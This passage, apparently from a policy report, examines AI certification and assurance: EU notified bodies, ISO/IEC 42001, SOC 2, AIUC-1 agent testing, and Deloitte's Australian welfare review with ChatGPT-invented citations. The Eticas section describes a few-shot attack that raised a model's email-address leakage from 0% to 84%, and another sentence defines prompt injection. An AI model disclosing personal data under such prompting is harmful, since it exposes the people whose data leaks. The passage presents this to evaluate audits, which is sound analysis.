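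Where a notified body is necessary, the provider chooses and pays it. The body must be independent of the provider and carry liability insurance. It examines the quality management system and the technical documents, and it has a right to the training and test data. It can access the trained model only if it gives reasons and has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. Afterwards, it must audit the provider periodically and may run further tests.

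A certifier can't issue certificates under the Act until a member state has designated it. The delays cited in the Omnibus suggest that few bodies are ready, and experience with medical devices suggests that designation will be slow. The EU's current medical device regulation dates from 2017, and by 2025 only about 50 notified bodies had qualified under it. Manufacturers complained of long queues for certificates, and the EU extended its deadlines more than once. A shortage also makes it harder for a regulator to suspend a careless certifier, because the certifier's clients would have no alternative.

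### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. In 1997 TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company, approved PIP's quality system, and it later approved the design of the implants. PIP could then put the CE mark on them and sell them across Europe. The approved design used a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a homemade gel based on much cheaper industrial silicone. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

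TÜV visited the factory eight times in about ten years and always announced its visits. Before each one, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and tidied the records. TÜV didn't test any implants or inspect PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited the factory after an unusual number of reported ruptures. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

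The case is a good example of Power's argument about audits. TÜV examined the system of control, which was in order on paper, but the fraud was in the product.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. In February 2017 the Court replied that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients can claim damages from them. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV reason for suspicion.

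A weakness of this rule is that a certifier that never opens the purchase records is less likely to find evidence that would oblige it to do more.

A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, more than ten years after the fraud was discovered, the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. Courts still had to decide how much each victim should receive. TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it and that it had followed the rules. Both claims may be true, but if TÜV did follow the rules, the rules were inadequate.

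The EU tightened its rules for notified bodies that certify medical devices. They must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. The AI Act requires periodic audits but sets no minimum for unannounced visits. It also leaves damages largely to national law, so whether people can recover damages from the same certifier could again depend on their country.

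An AI provider could deceive a notified body as PIP did, by showing it one version of a model and selling another. This would be easier to detect in one respect, because an inspector could buy access to the version on sale and repeat the tests without cutting open a product. But honest providers also change their models frequently, and somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new certificate. Most stand-alone systems would have no notified body checking them as TÜV checked PIP, so only a public authority could catch the provider, and probably only after the system was in use.

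### What EU law demands of private rule-makers

The oldest EU decision on handing power to private bodies is *Meroni*, from 1958. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy on scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, objected to its bill, and the Court of Justice agreed. It held that a European institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it can strictly review. The institution can't delegate wide discretion to make policy, or let the private body escape duties that would bind the institution itself, such as the duty to give reasons.

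Deciding how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable looks a lot like making policy. The standards system is usually defended on the grounds that harmonised standards are voluntary and that the Commission makes the legally important decision when it cites one. EU courts have not struck down the system under *Meroni*, but this defence has become weaker. Most providers are likely to follow the standards in practice, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the right procedure and matches the law. JTC 21's draft on risk management avoids part of the problem by letting providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but they have even less of a public mandate than the committee.

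In *James Elliott Construction*, decided in 2016, an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that had swollen and cracked the floors of a new building. The contract referred to a harmonised standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU Court of Justice could interpret it. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard is "part of EU law" once the Commission has cited it, partly because the Commission starts and supervises the process. For AI, this means that a person who disputes the meaning of a cited standard can ask a national court to refer the question to EU judges, so the committee's interpretation isn't final. But judges can only interpret a standard after somebody has brought a case. The decision also doesn't balance the committee's membership or make the standards bodies liable for a bad standard.

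If standards are law, people should be able to read them without paying. Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, and when two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards on toy safety, it refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in reading the law outweighed the Commission's reasons for refusing. A job applicant can therefore ask to see the standard that a hiring system follows, but has no right to see the provider's risk file, which contains the actual threshold for acceptable bias.

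The ruling also covered only finished standards, so the public gains a right to read a standard only after the committee has made its choices. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, notes that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts aren't law until it cites them, and that releasing the preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

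Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with published affiliations and minutes, and consultants to name their clients. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a reasonable objection to banning people with an interest, but the committee could require them to declare it and still let them take part.

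The European Ombudsman found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is trying to involve more of civil society, but stressed that the process should be transparent. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request that the Commission ensure this transparency at the standards organisations. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act, and JTC 21 had already sent out its drafts on risk management and human oversight.

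## Certificates that customers demand, from ISO/IEC 42001 to AIUC-1

Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI won't apply until December 2027, and no federal law in the United States generally requires companies to have their AI certified. Companies buy certificates anyway, because large customers ask for them before signing a contract. A single customer can therefore impose a standard on all its suppliers.

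The payment card industry has long worked like this. Companies that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard from a council founded by the card brands. Microsoft must comply with PCI DSS and requires the same of suppliers that process its payments, according to its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026). The guide now also sets requirements for AI.

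### From the standard to the purchase order

Microsoft's guide accepts only ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for its AI rules. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and routines for developing or using AI.

Private certifiers, such as the American compliance firm Schellman, check companies against the standard. Schellman is itself accredited by ANAB, an American body. Sensiba, another audit firm, dates ANAB's first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to September 2024. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers who do this work, came out ten months later, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). The first certifiers therefore started work before the international bodies had settled what an AI auditor needs to know. ISO/IEC 42006 adds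 to an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems, and the additions cover the particular difficulties of AI in areas such as ethics, data quality and transparency, according to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) from EVS, Estonia's standards body.

Every supplier of AI systems to Microsoft must confirm each year that it meets Section K of Microsoft's data protection rules. Section K covers risk management, oversight and AI-driven decisions, according to Schellman. The supplier must also pay for an independent assessment against Section K or present an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software blocks new orders to suppliers that haven't complied.

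An earlier version of Microsoft's rules required the certificate from suppliers whose AI could have legal or psychological effects on people. Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* describes how Microsoft released a draft of that version. However, Microsoft didn't have to answer objections before adopting the rules or changing them again.

A supplier that takes the assessment route chooses its own assessor, whose letter to Microsoft must contain no reservations. The supplier has to fix any problem the assessor finds before submitting the letter. This is a good way to get problems fixed, but Microsoft can't learn from the letter what they were or whether the supplier passed easily or barely. The guide also asks cloud software suppliers not to send a security certificate for a data centre when the contract requires one for the software, presumably because some suppliers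 have done so.

A company that sets up an AI review committee to satisfy Microsoft will probably use it for other customers' projects too, and may ask its own suppliers for the same certificate. If enough companies do this, judges may come to treat such committees as a sign of reasonable care, much as they did with the personnel policies that Edelman studied. In this way, ISO/IEC 42001 could become normal practice in Europe, although the European Commission rejected it as a basis for the AI Act.

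### Three instruments compared

Buyers also consider two American alternatives to ISO/IEC 42001. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls. AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, meaning software that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as answering customers or writing code.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | The organisation's system for managing AI | Controls over information systems, such as limits on who can see customer data | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
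| Who does the work | An accredited certifier | A licensed accountant | AIUC, the company behind the standard, tests the agent, and an auditor that AIUC has approved collects the other evidence |
| How often | Full audit every three years, with yearly checks in between | Usually every year | Audit every year, technical tests every quarter |
| What a pass means | The company has a working process for AI risks | The controls met the criteria on a given date or over a given period | The agent did well enough in the tests, and the required controls were in place |

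SOC 2 is the oldest of the three and the most familiar to software buyers. Its criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Every report covers security, and the audited company decides whether to add subjects such as privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a single day. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over several months. Buyers who sign a confidentiality agreement can usually read the full report, including any failures the accountant found, so they learn more from it than from a one-page ISO certificate.

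An accountant can complete a SOC 2 report without testing any of an AI model's answers. Microsoft may accept a SOC 2 report as evidence for its security rules, but not for its AI rules. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

Accounting firms review each other's SOC 2 work, much as they did with financial audits before Enron, because the PCAOB, which inspects auditors of listed companies, has no authority over SOC 2 reports. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA has issued guidance to help reviewers identify risks in this work. In Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a cybersecurity executive warns that auditors' promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility.

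### How a certified company can have a leaky model

A company that applies ISO/IEC 42001 chooses which parts of its business to include, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and explains which of the standard's controls it will use. The certifier checks whether the resulting management system meets the standard's requirements and whether the company follows that system. As with the EU's draft standard on risk management, this is mostly a compliance audit.

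An example in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how much this can leave out. The three work at Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. Their example uses published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, from the academic benchmark DecodingTrust. In one test, researchers give a model someone's email address and then try to get the model to reveal it. GPT-4-0314 revealed the address in 0% of trials when researchers simply asked, 51% when they first showed it one example of a model giving out such information, and 84% when they showed it three.

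Suppose a company's written test procedure is to ask the model for the address without giving it any examples. The company runs the test, records a leakage rate of zero, has a manager sign the record and reviews the procedure every year. A certifier might find nothing wrong, although anyone who spent five minutes attacking the model could get the address. A good certifier might ask why the company didn't try stronger attacks, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum leakage rate.

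The certificate has some value, because preparing for the audit forces a company to list its AI systems and make someone responsible for them. A company that has done neither can't manage the risks of those systems. But a buyer who wants to know how a model behaves needs test results for that model.

### When the auditor decides what is severe

Testing the model still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide how much leakage is too much. Eticas gives each result a severity score of up to 5 and bases the model's grade, from A to E, on the worst score. A leakage rate of 60% or more scores 5, so the 84% result gives GPT-4-0314 an E. If Eticas had averaged the three rates instead, the result would have been 45%, below the threshold for a score of 5.

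Eticas uses a stricter threshold for personal data that a model memorised in training. A rate of 30% is enough for a score of 5, because the people affected do not know that the model has their data. The distinction is sensible, but it is a private firm's judgement about how much a breach of privacy matters, and another auditor could set both thresholds at 10% or 90%.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues based the taxonomy on Eticas's audits of more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors, and they call its structure "a residue of practice, not a neutral partition of the risk space". They can best test the risks that clients kept bringing them. An auditor that had mostly worked on hiring and public services would know a lot about discrimination and perhaps little about a model's ability to help build a weapon, and its next client would get an audit with the same emphasis.

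The taxonomy divides AI risks into 70 subcategories. Eticas has published definitions for 32 of them, but it has disclosed the full set of thresholds only for the leakage example and calls those a first attempt. Keeping the rest private protects its business and may make it harder for companies to train a model to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a B from Eticas is better or worse than a B from a competitor. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and complain that regulators can't readily compare audits from different providers. A shared vocabulary would help, but the grades would still depend on thresholds that each firm sets.

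### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that regulation from above is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were retreating from their voluntary promises. He proposed insurance as a third option, in which insurers would require good practice in return for cover and customers would demand the certificate, as they do with SOC 2.

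AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory, according to ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. It covers risks that SOC 2 doesn't, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an agent that reads it. AIUC tests the agent itself by attacking it, and repeats the tests every quarter. This is a clear advantage over the other two instruments, because a company can change its agent many times between annual audits.

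An approved auditor collects the remaining evidence. Schellman (2026) became the first such auditor in February, and others have followed, including BSI, the British certifier. Only AIUC itself accredits these firms for AIUC-1, whereas certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 have outside accreditation.

Zeltser points out two weaknesses in AIUC-1. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and which of its tools to include. Vendors can also pass some controls on safety and effects on society with documents alone. He advises buyers to find out which agent and model version the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

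The bigger problem is that AIUC combines so many roles, more than Arthur Andersen had when it got into trouble. It writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. Its staff also help applicants find and fix gaps before the audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security standards.

AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, describes AIUC as earning commission on a partner insurer's policies. Suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year, AIUC's commission is 15% and the agent causes a $5 million loss. AIUC would keep its $15,000 and the insurer would pay the $5 million. An insurer that kept losing money would eventually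 demand tougher tests or leave, so AIUC would still have a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than if it paid the claims itself.

Despite these problems, AIUC-1 has spread quickly. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added it to a public registry where buyers look up suppliers' certificates. In November the accounting software company BlackLine advertised itself as the first in its field to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026).

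### The accountants move in

Accountants want to do more of this work. In July 2025 the AICPA and CPA Canada published a joint paper arguing that their members were well placed to provide assurance for AI, and CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) named PwC as a firm already doing so. KPMG announced AI assurance services the same year, including model risk assessments and hands-on testing (Accounting Today, *Tech news*) and formal reports against standards such as SOC (CPA Practice Advisor, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). In the same announcement, KPMG's head of advisory promoted "an integrated AI readiness and assurance approach", so KPMG sells both preparation for an assessment and the assessment itself. Accountants' professional rules limit how far a firm can do both for one client.

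KPMG has also obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own AI products, aIQ Capture, after more than 900 technical tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, CFO Dive reported. KPMG acknowledged that a certificate doesn't eliminate risk. It is joining the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of more than 250 security executives from large American companies that helps shape the standard, according to KPMG. Those who help write the requirements are therefore often buyers of AI products, and they now include a firm that sells AI assurance.

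In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy reported that the scheme was still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

The partnership could make the auditors more accountable, since a state board can take away an accountant's licence, while an auditor of AIUC-1 alone mainly risks losing AIUC's approval. But the partnership doesn't separate AIUC's many roles, and the AICPA also has several, since it writes the SOC 2 criteria, runs the peer reviews and represents the accountants who sell the reports.

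The partners call the scheme the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Businesses buy the certification, so a focus on business risk is natural. But if an agent wrongly rejects a tenant's application, the harm to the tenant is a business risk only if the tenant might sue or go to the press.

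### A seal without the yearly check

Online privacy seals show what can happen when a certifier has little supervision. TRUSTe, an American company, sold websites a seal to reassure visitors about how the sites used personal data, and promised to recheck each site every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

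The seal had been a poor guide to trustworthiness even earlier. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified websites with others, using independent ratings of whether a site sent spam or spread harmful software. Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He argued that dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal and could easily meet its requirements.

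Something similar could happen with AI certificates if passing is easy, because a vendor with a bad reputation needs a certificate more than a vendor that buyers already trust. Buyers should be able to detect skipped tests under AIUC-1 by asking for the quarterly results, but a purchasing department that just needs a document to upload has little reason to ask.

### Testing a framework borrowed from accounting

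Few studies have examined whether assurance improves AI systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried out a framework that borrows from accounting. The assessor interviews the people involved with a system, from executives to the people it affects, and examines its data, code and documents. The assessor then rates each stage of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Unlike a management system certificate, the framework rates process and outcome separately. For example, a team might earn a high process rating by carefully planning how a tool will fit into an office's work, but the outcome would still get the lowest rating if the office would have done better without the tool.

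The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, in language taken from financial auditing. The lowest means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge, so a company can't improve its grade by withholding information.

Kim and colleagues tested the framework on two tools. One labelled documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. The other was for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. They also gave six specialists a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. They conclude that the framework is usable and can find problems specific to a system, but they describe the evidence as exploratory.

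The evidence is thin because the team applied its own framework, found the specialists partly through its own contacts and studied one tool that the company had already shut down. The framework calls for interviews with the people a system affects, but none of the eleven interviewees was seeking housing assistance. The study also didn't follow the organisations to see whether the recommendations improved their systems. Kim and colleagues say that this would require a randomised study over several years.

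They also assume, without testing it, that good processes lead to good systems. ISO/IEC 42001 relies on this assumption even more, since its certifiers needn't measure outcomes at all. The assumption is plausible, but the Gujarat experiment shows that researchers can test such things properly. They could, for example, offer free certification to some companies at random and not to others, then attack the AI systems of both groups.

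### Britain's plan for an assurance market

The British government wants this business to grow. A 2024 study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance, 84 of them specialists, and that they contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy. It projected that their contribution could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035.

The department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, identified four obstacles to growth: doubts about the quality of assurance, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about AI systems and too little innovation. The government promised to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to professional certification for individual assessors. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and planned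 to open applications in spring 2026.

Starting with individuals makes sense while the methods are unsettled, because an accreditation body can't check a firm's work against standards that don't exist yet. A professional body could also expel careless members. Revenue is a poor measure of success for this market, since an assessor who passes everyone may sell more than one who finds faults. The roadmap didn't oblige any company to buy assurance or to show an assessor its model, so demand still depended largely on what customers and insurers asked for.

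## Consultancies hired by governments in Australia and the EU

Governments buy assurance as well as promoting it. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000 ($290,000), to review an automated system that penalises welfare recipients. The department runs the system, so it chose and paid the reviewer of its own work. Deloitte's report was still harshly critical, but it cited books that don't exist and attributed a quotation to a judge who never wrote it.

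### What Deloitte found

Australians on unemployment payments have to attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, a person who misses one can have a payment suspended and get a demerit point. People who collect enough demerits enter a "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first further failure and two weeks' for the second, and have their payment cancelled for the third. Private employment services report most of the failures, and software handles much of the rest of the process. In late 2024 about 640,000 people a month were subject to these obligations.

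The department wanted to know whether the system followed the law and its own policies, and asked for an in-depth review of the code. Deloitte concluded in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) that it couldn't give assurance about the software's decisions, the rules behind them or the department's supervision.

The department had already disclosed three incidents, affecting at least 1,326 people, which it called IT defects. Deloitte found that in two of the three, the software had worked as designed, but the designers had mistranslated policy into code. A test of whether the program ran as designed would have missed the flaws behind 1,253 of the 1,326 cases. The department's technical staff had introduced the third fault while repairing an earlier one.

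The law also requires an official to make certain judgements before a penalty, such as whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever allowed for these judgements. In September 2024 the department paused one type of cancellation because the system wasn't following the law, but 45 more people lost their payments after the pause.

Deloitte based these findings on the code, interviews with staff, internal documents and the department's public statements, not on the false references. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, a public watchdog, separately concluded that cancellations under one of the provisions had been unlawful.

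The Antipoverty Centre complained in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government's wilful negligence* that the review's scope excluded inconsistency in how employment services apply suspensions. This is a large omission, since Deloitte itself cites an estimate that these services initiate more than 85% of penalties and warnings.

Deloitte described the work behind the "Statement of Assurance" as advisory and said it had not followed Australia's auditing and assurance standards, so the statement was not assurance in an accountant's sense. The firm accepted no duty of care to anyone except the government, so a jobseeker harmed by a mistake in the review would probably have no claim against it.

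### The false references

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references and told the media, according to AP. On August 22, 2025, a journalist sent the department a list of them. The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she had not written, one of which Deloitte had cited six times. Five days later, the journalist reported an invented quotation from *Amato*, a 2019 case about Robodebt, an earlier scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Deloitte attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and misspelled the judge's name.

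Deloitte initially played this down. In correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, the firm proposed telling the press that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources. It also sent the department replacement sources. In all six places, it replaced Crawford's nonexistent book with a chapter she had written with two colleagues. It replaced an invented article about lessons from the social security system with a real one about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, and added a general article on regulation. The passages probably weren't based on either the original sources or the replacements, since Deloitte could swap them so easily.

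Deloitte explained its use of AI in a September letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. With the employment department's consent, Deloitte's team had used a ChatGPT-based tool, running in the department's cloud account, to analyse the system's code. Near the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI tool, to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to complete and format citations. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

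The client hadn't agreed to this second use. In its letter, Deloitte claimed it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). She also noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she asked the firm to return the final instalment.

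Deloitte repaid that instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the head of the department and accepted that the firm hadn't followed appropriate review processes (Deloitte, 2025). According to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), officials at the Department of Finance, which manages the government's list of approved consultants, had learned of the errors from the media.

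The corrected version of September 26 has new references and a rewritten summary of the court case, and it discloses the code analysis tool. Deloitte left its findings and recommendations unchanged. PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* quotes Rudge arguing that nobody can trust the recommendations, because they rest on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. His criticism seems too strong for the main findings, which have other support. It is fairer when applied to the recommendations for rebuilding the system, since outsiders can't read the code or the interviews and have to trust that Deloitte was careful.

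Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review of the document before the firm reissued it, but there is still some reason to doubt the care taken. The corrected statement gives 194,670 as the number of people with suspended payments in the last quarter of 2024, "or on average, 48,667 per month". That average divides the total by four, but a quarter has three months, so it should be 64,890.

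### What the client checked

The department checked the draft's footnotes before publication, and on July 1 an official emailed Deloitte a list of problems, including broken links and missing page numbers. The official treated them as formatting issues, and nobody seems to have noticed that some of the cited works didn't exist.

After the press inquiries, department staff checked each reference and marked dozens for review, some only because of a wrong date. They did not flag an article that Deloitte had cited twice, each time in a different journal. They also did not flag a web address ending in repeated fragments of the department's own address, which look like the remains of a pasted ChatGPT answer.

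Looking up a book in a library catalogue takes no expertise in welfare law, so a shortage of specialists can't fully explain the department's failure to do it. The department may have assumed that a Big Four firm had already checked. It would have found it much harder to check the code analysis or judge whether Deloitte's proposed redesign was the right remedy.

### New rules for consultants

The government changed its standard documents for hiring consultants soon afterwards. Departments must now decide for each project whether to allow AI. If they do, the consultant must explain which systems it will use and how, use only those the department approves, check their output and keep detailed records, according to a notice from the Department of Finance. *Appendix A* of the public service's AI plan set a deadline of early 2026 for adding similar clauses to other standard government contracts.

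These rules still allow consultancies to use AI. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) reminds officials that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive. That is reasonable, since AI is useful for reading a large, complicated code base. But Deloitte already had internal rules on reviewing AI output, and they didn't prevent the errors. The new clauses make such a failure a breach of contract, although this only helps if the client discovers it.

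Financial penalties are small for a firm of Deloitte's size, so losing access to government work would be a stronger threat. In August 2024 the Department of Finance suspended McNair yellowSquares, a research company, from the list of approved consultants for about a year, over incidents that an outside investigator blamed on one employee. In December 2025 the department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

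Procurement rules that took effect in November 2025 also require officials to consider a supplier's ethical conduct. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing, mentions three reports to the Senate on large consultancy contracts, none of which recorded a breach of the supplier code of conduct. Those reports cover only contracts worth at least A$2 million, so they leave out the smaller welfare review contract. The latest report does list Deloitte contracts of about A$7.5 million each with the defence and education departments.

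### Contractors for the EU's code of practice

The European Commission hired consultants for work closer to rule-making. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers of models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but following it gives developers a recognised way to show compliance, so its wording can matter almost as much as the Act's.

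Thirteen outside experts drafted the code and were responsible for its text, and close to a thousand participants had the chance to comment. The AI Office also hired two consultancies, Wavestone of France and Intellera of Italy, along with the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting (Euronews, 2025).

Outsiders could not easily tell where support ended and drafting began. Someone used AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, to ask the AI Office for any papers describing the tasks of Wavestone and Intellera. A contractor that summarises hundreds of comments can influence which ones the experts notice, even if it writes none of the code. This is a reason to publish the tasks, but it isn't evidence that the contractors changed anything.

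Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, alleging that the consultancies had conflicts of interest. Such firms make money by helping businesses adopt AI, often in partnership with the developers that the code covers. Accenture, which has partnerships with Microsoft and Google, had announced in 2024 that it was buying Intellera. The campaigners had first raised the problem in late April and said the Commission hadn't responded, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

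Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues more broadly that lobbying had already weakened the Act's binding duties for general-purpose models and moved important safeguards into a voluntary code, and that the drafting process then sidelined civil society. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts, a far more direct route to influence than a consultant's commercial ties, and one the Commission had openly chosen. The Commission could still have easily managed the consultancies' possible conflict of interest, for example by requiring them to disclose their AI clients and partnerships.

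In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help it assess severe risks from AI models. Five of the six lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. Contractors for these lots are supposed to work out how the harm could happen, build tests for it and write a reference procedure for running the tests. The sixth lot is for software to test AI agents.

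The European Commission's contractors will help write the criteria for judging whether a model is dangerous. The Commission selects and pays them, so they have less reason to please developers than evaluators hired by developers do. But few organisations can do this work, and some of them also test models for developers or depend on developers for access to models. The safety unit's staff of just over 40 will have to recognise when a contractor has written a test that is too easy.

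### Does buying advice weaken the state?

In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that heavy use of consultants leaves governments less capable. Officials learn by doing the work, so a department that hands it to a consultancy loses the chance to learn. It then has fewer people who could do the next job, so it hires consultants again. It also becomes worse at telling real expertise from a confident presentation, which makes it easier for consultancies to sell to.

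A government audit put Australia's spending on outside labour in 2021–22 at A$20.8 billion, which paid for the equivalent of nearly 54,000 full-time workers. Most of this money went on contractors and outsourced services, not on advice, and the total doesn't show whether public servants lost any skills.

English hospitals provide better evidence. Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied 120 hospital trusts over four years for *The Impact of Management Consultants on Public Service Efficiency* (2019). They found that trusts that spent more on consultants tended to become slightly less efficient. In *The Management Consultancy Effect* (2022), Andrew Sturdy and colleagues found that hiring consultants tended to lead to further hiring, as Mazzucato and Collington would predict.

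Struggling hospitals may be more likely to hire consultants, and statistical controls can't completely rule this out. The studies also measured efficiency and spending, not staff skills. They are evidence against the idea that consultants usually pay for themselves in hospitals, but only indirect evidence that consultants erode skills.

Consultants can also teach their clients lasting skills. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of Indian textile plants months of free, intensive consulting. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. When the researchers returned years later, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than the comparison group. These were private factories, and the consultants' job was to teach, whereas governments often pay only for a report.

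Defenders of consulting argue that governments sometimes need an expert too briefly to justify keeping one on the payroll. For example, a department might rebuild a benefits system only once in fifteen years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2025) calls professional services a normal part of government and says very little of the budget goes to management consultants.

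The argument for hiring consultants is weaker when a government repeatedly needs the same skill. Canada's federal departments spent nearly C$240 million on Big Four consulting contracts in 2024, according to The Deep Dive's *Big Four Consultants Made $240 Million From Canadian Government in 2024* (2025). Yves Giroux, the parliamentary budget officer, called it "bizarre" that the same firms kept winning contracts for the same types of expertise. Some of those contracts may have met brief needs in different departments, but a government that keeps buying the same skill could hire people with that skill and share them between departments. Australia created an in-house consulting unit in 2023 partly to do this.

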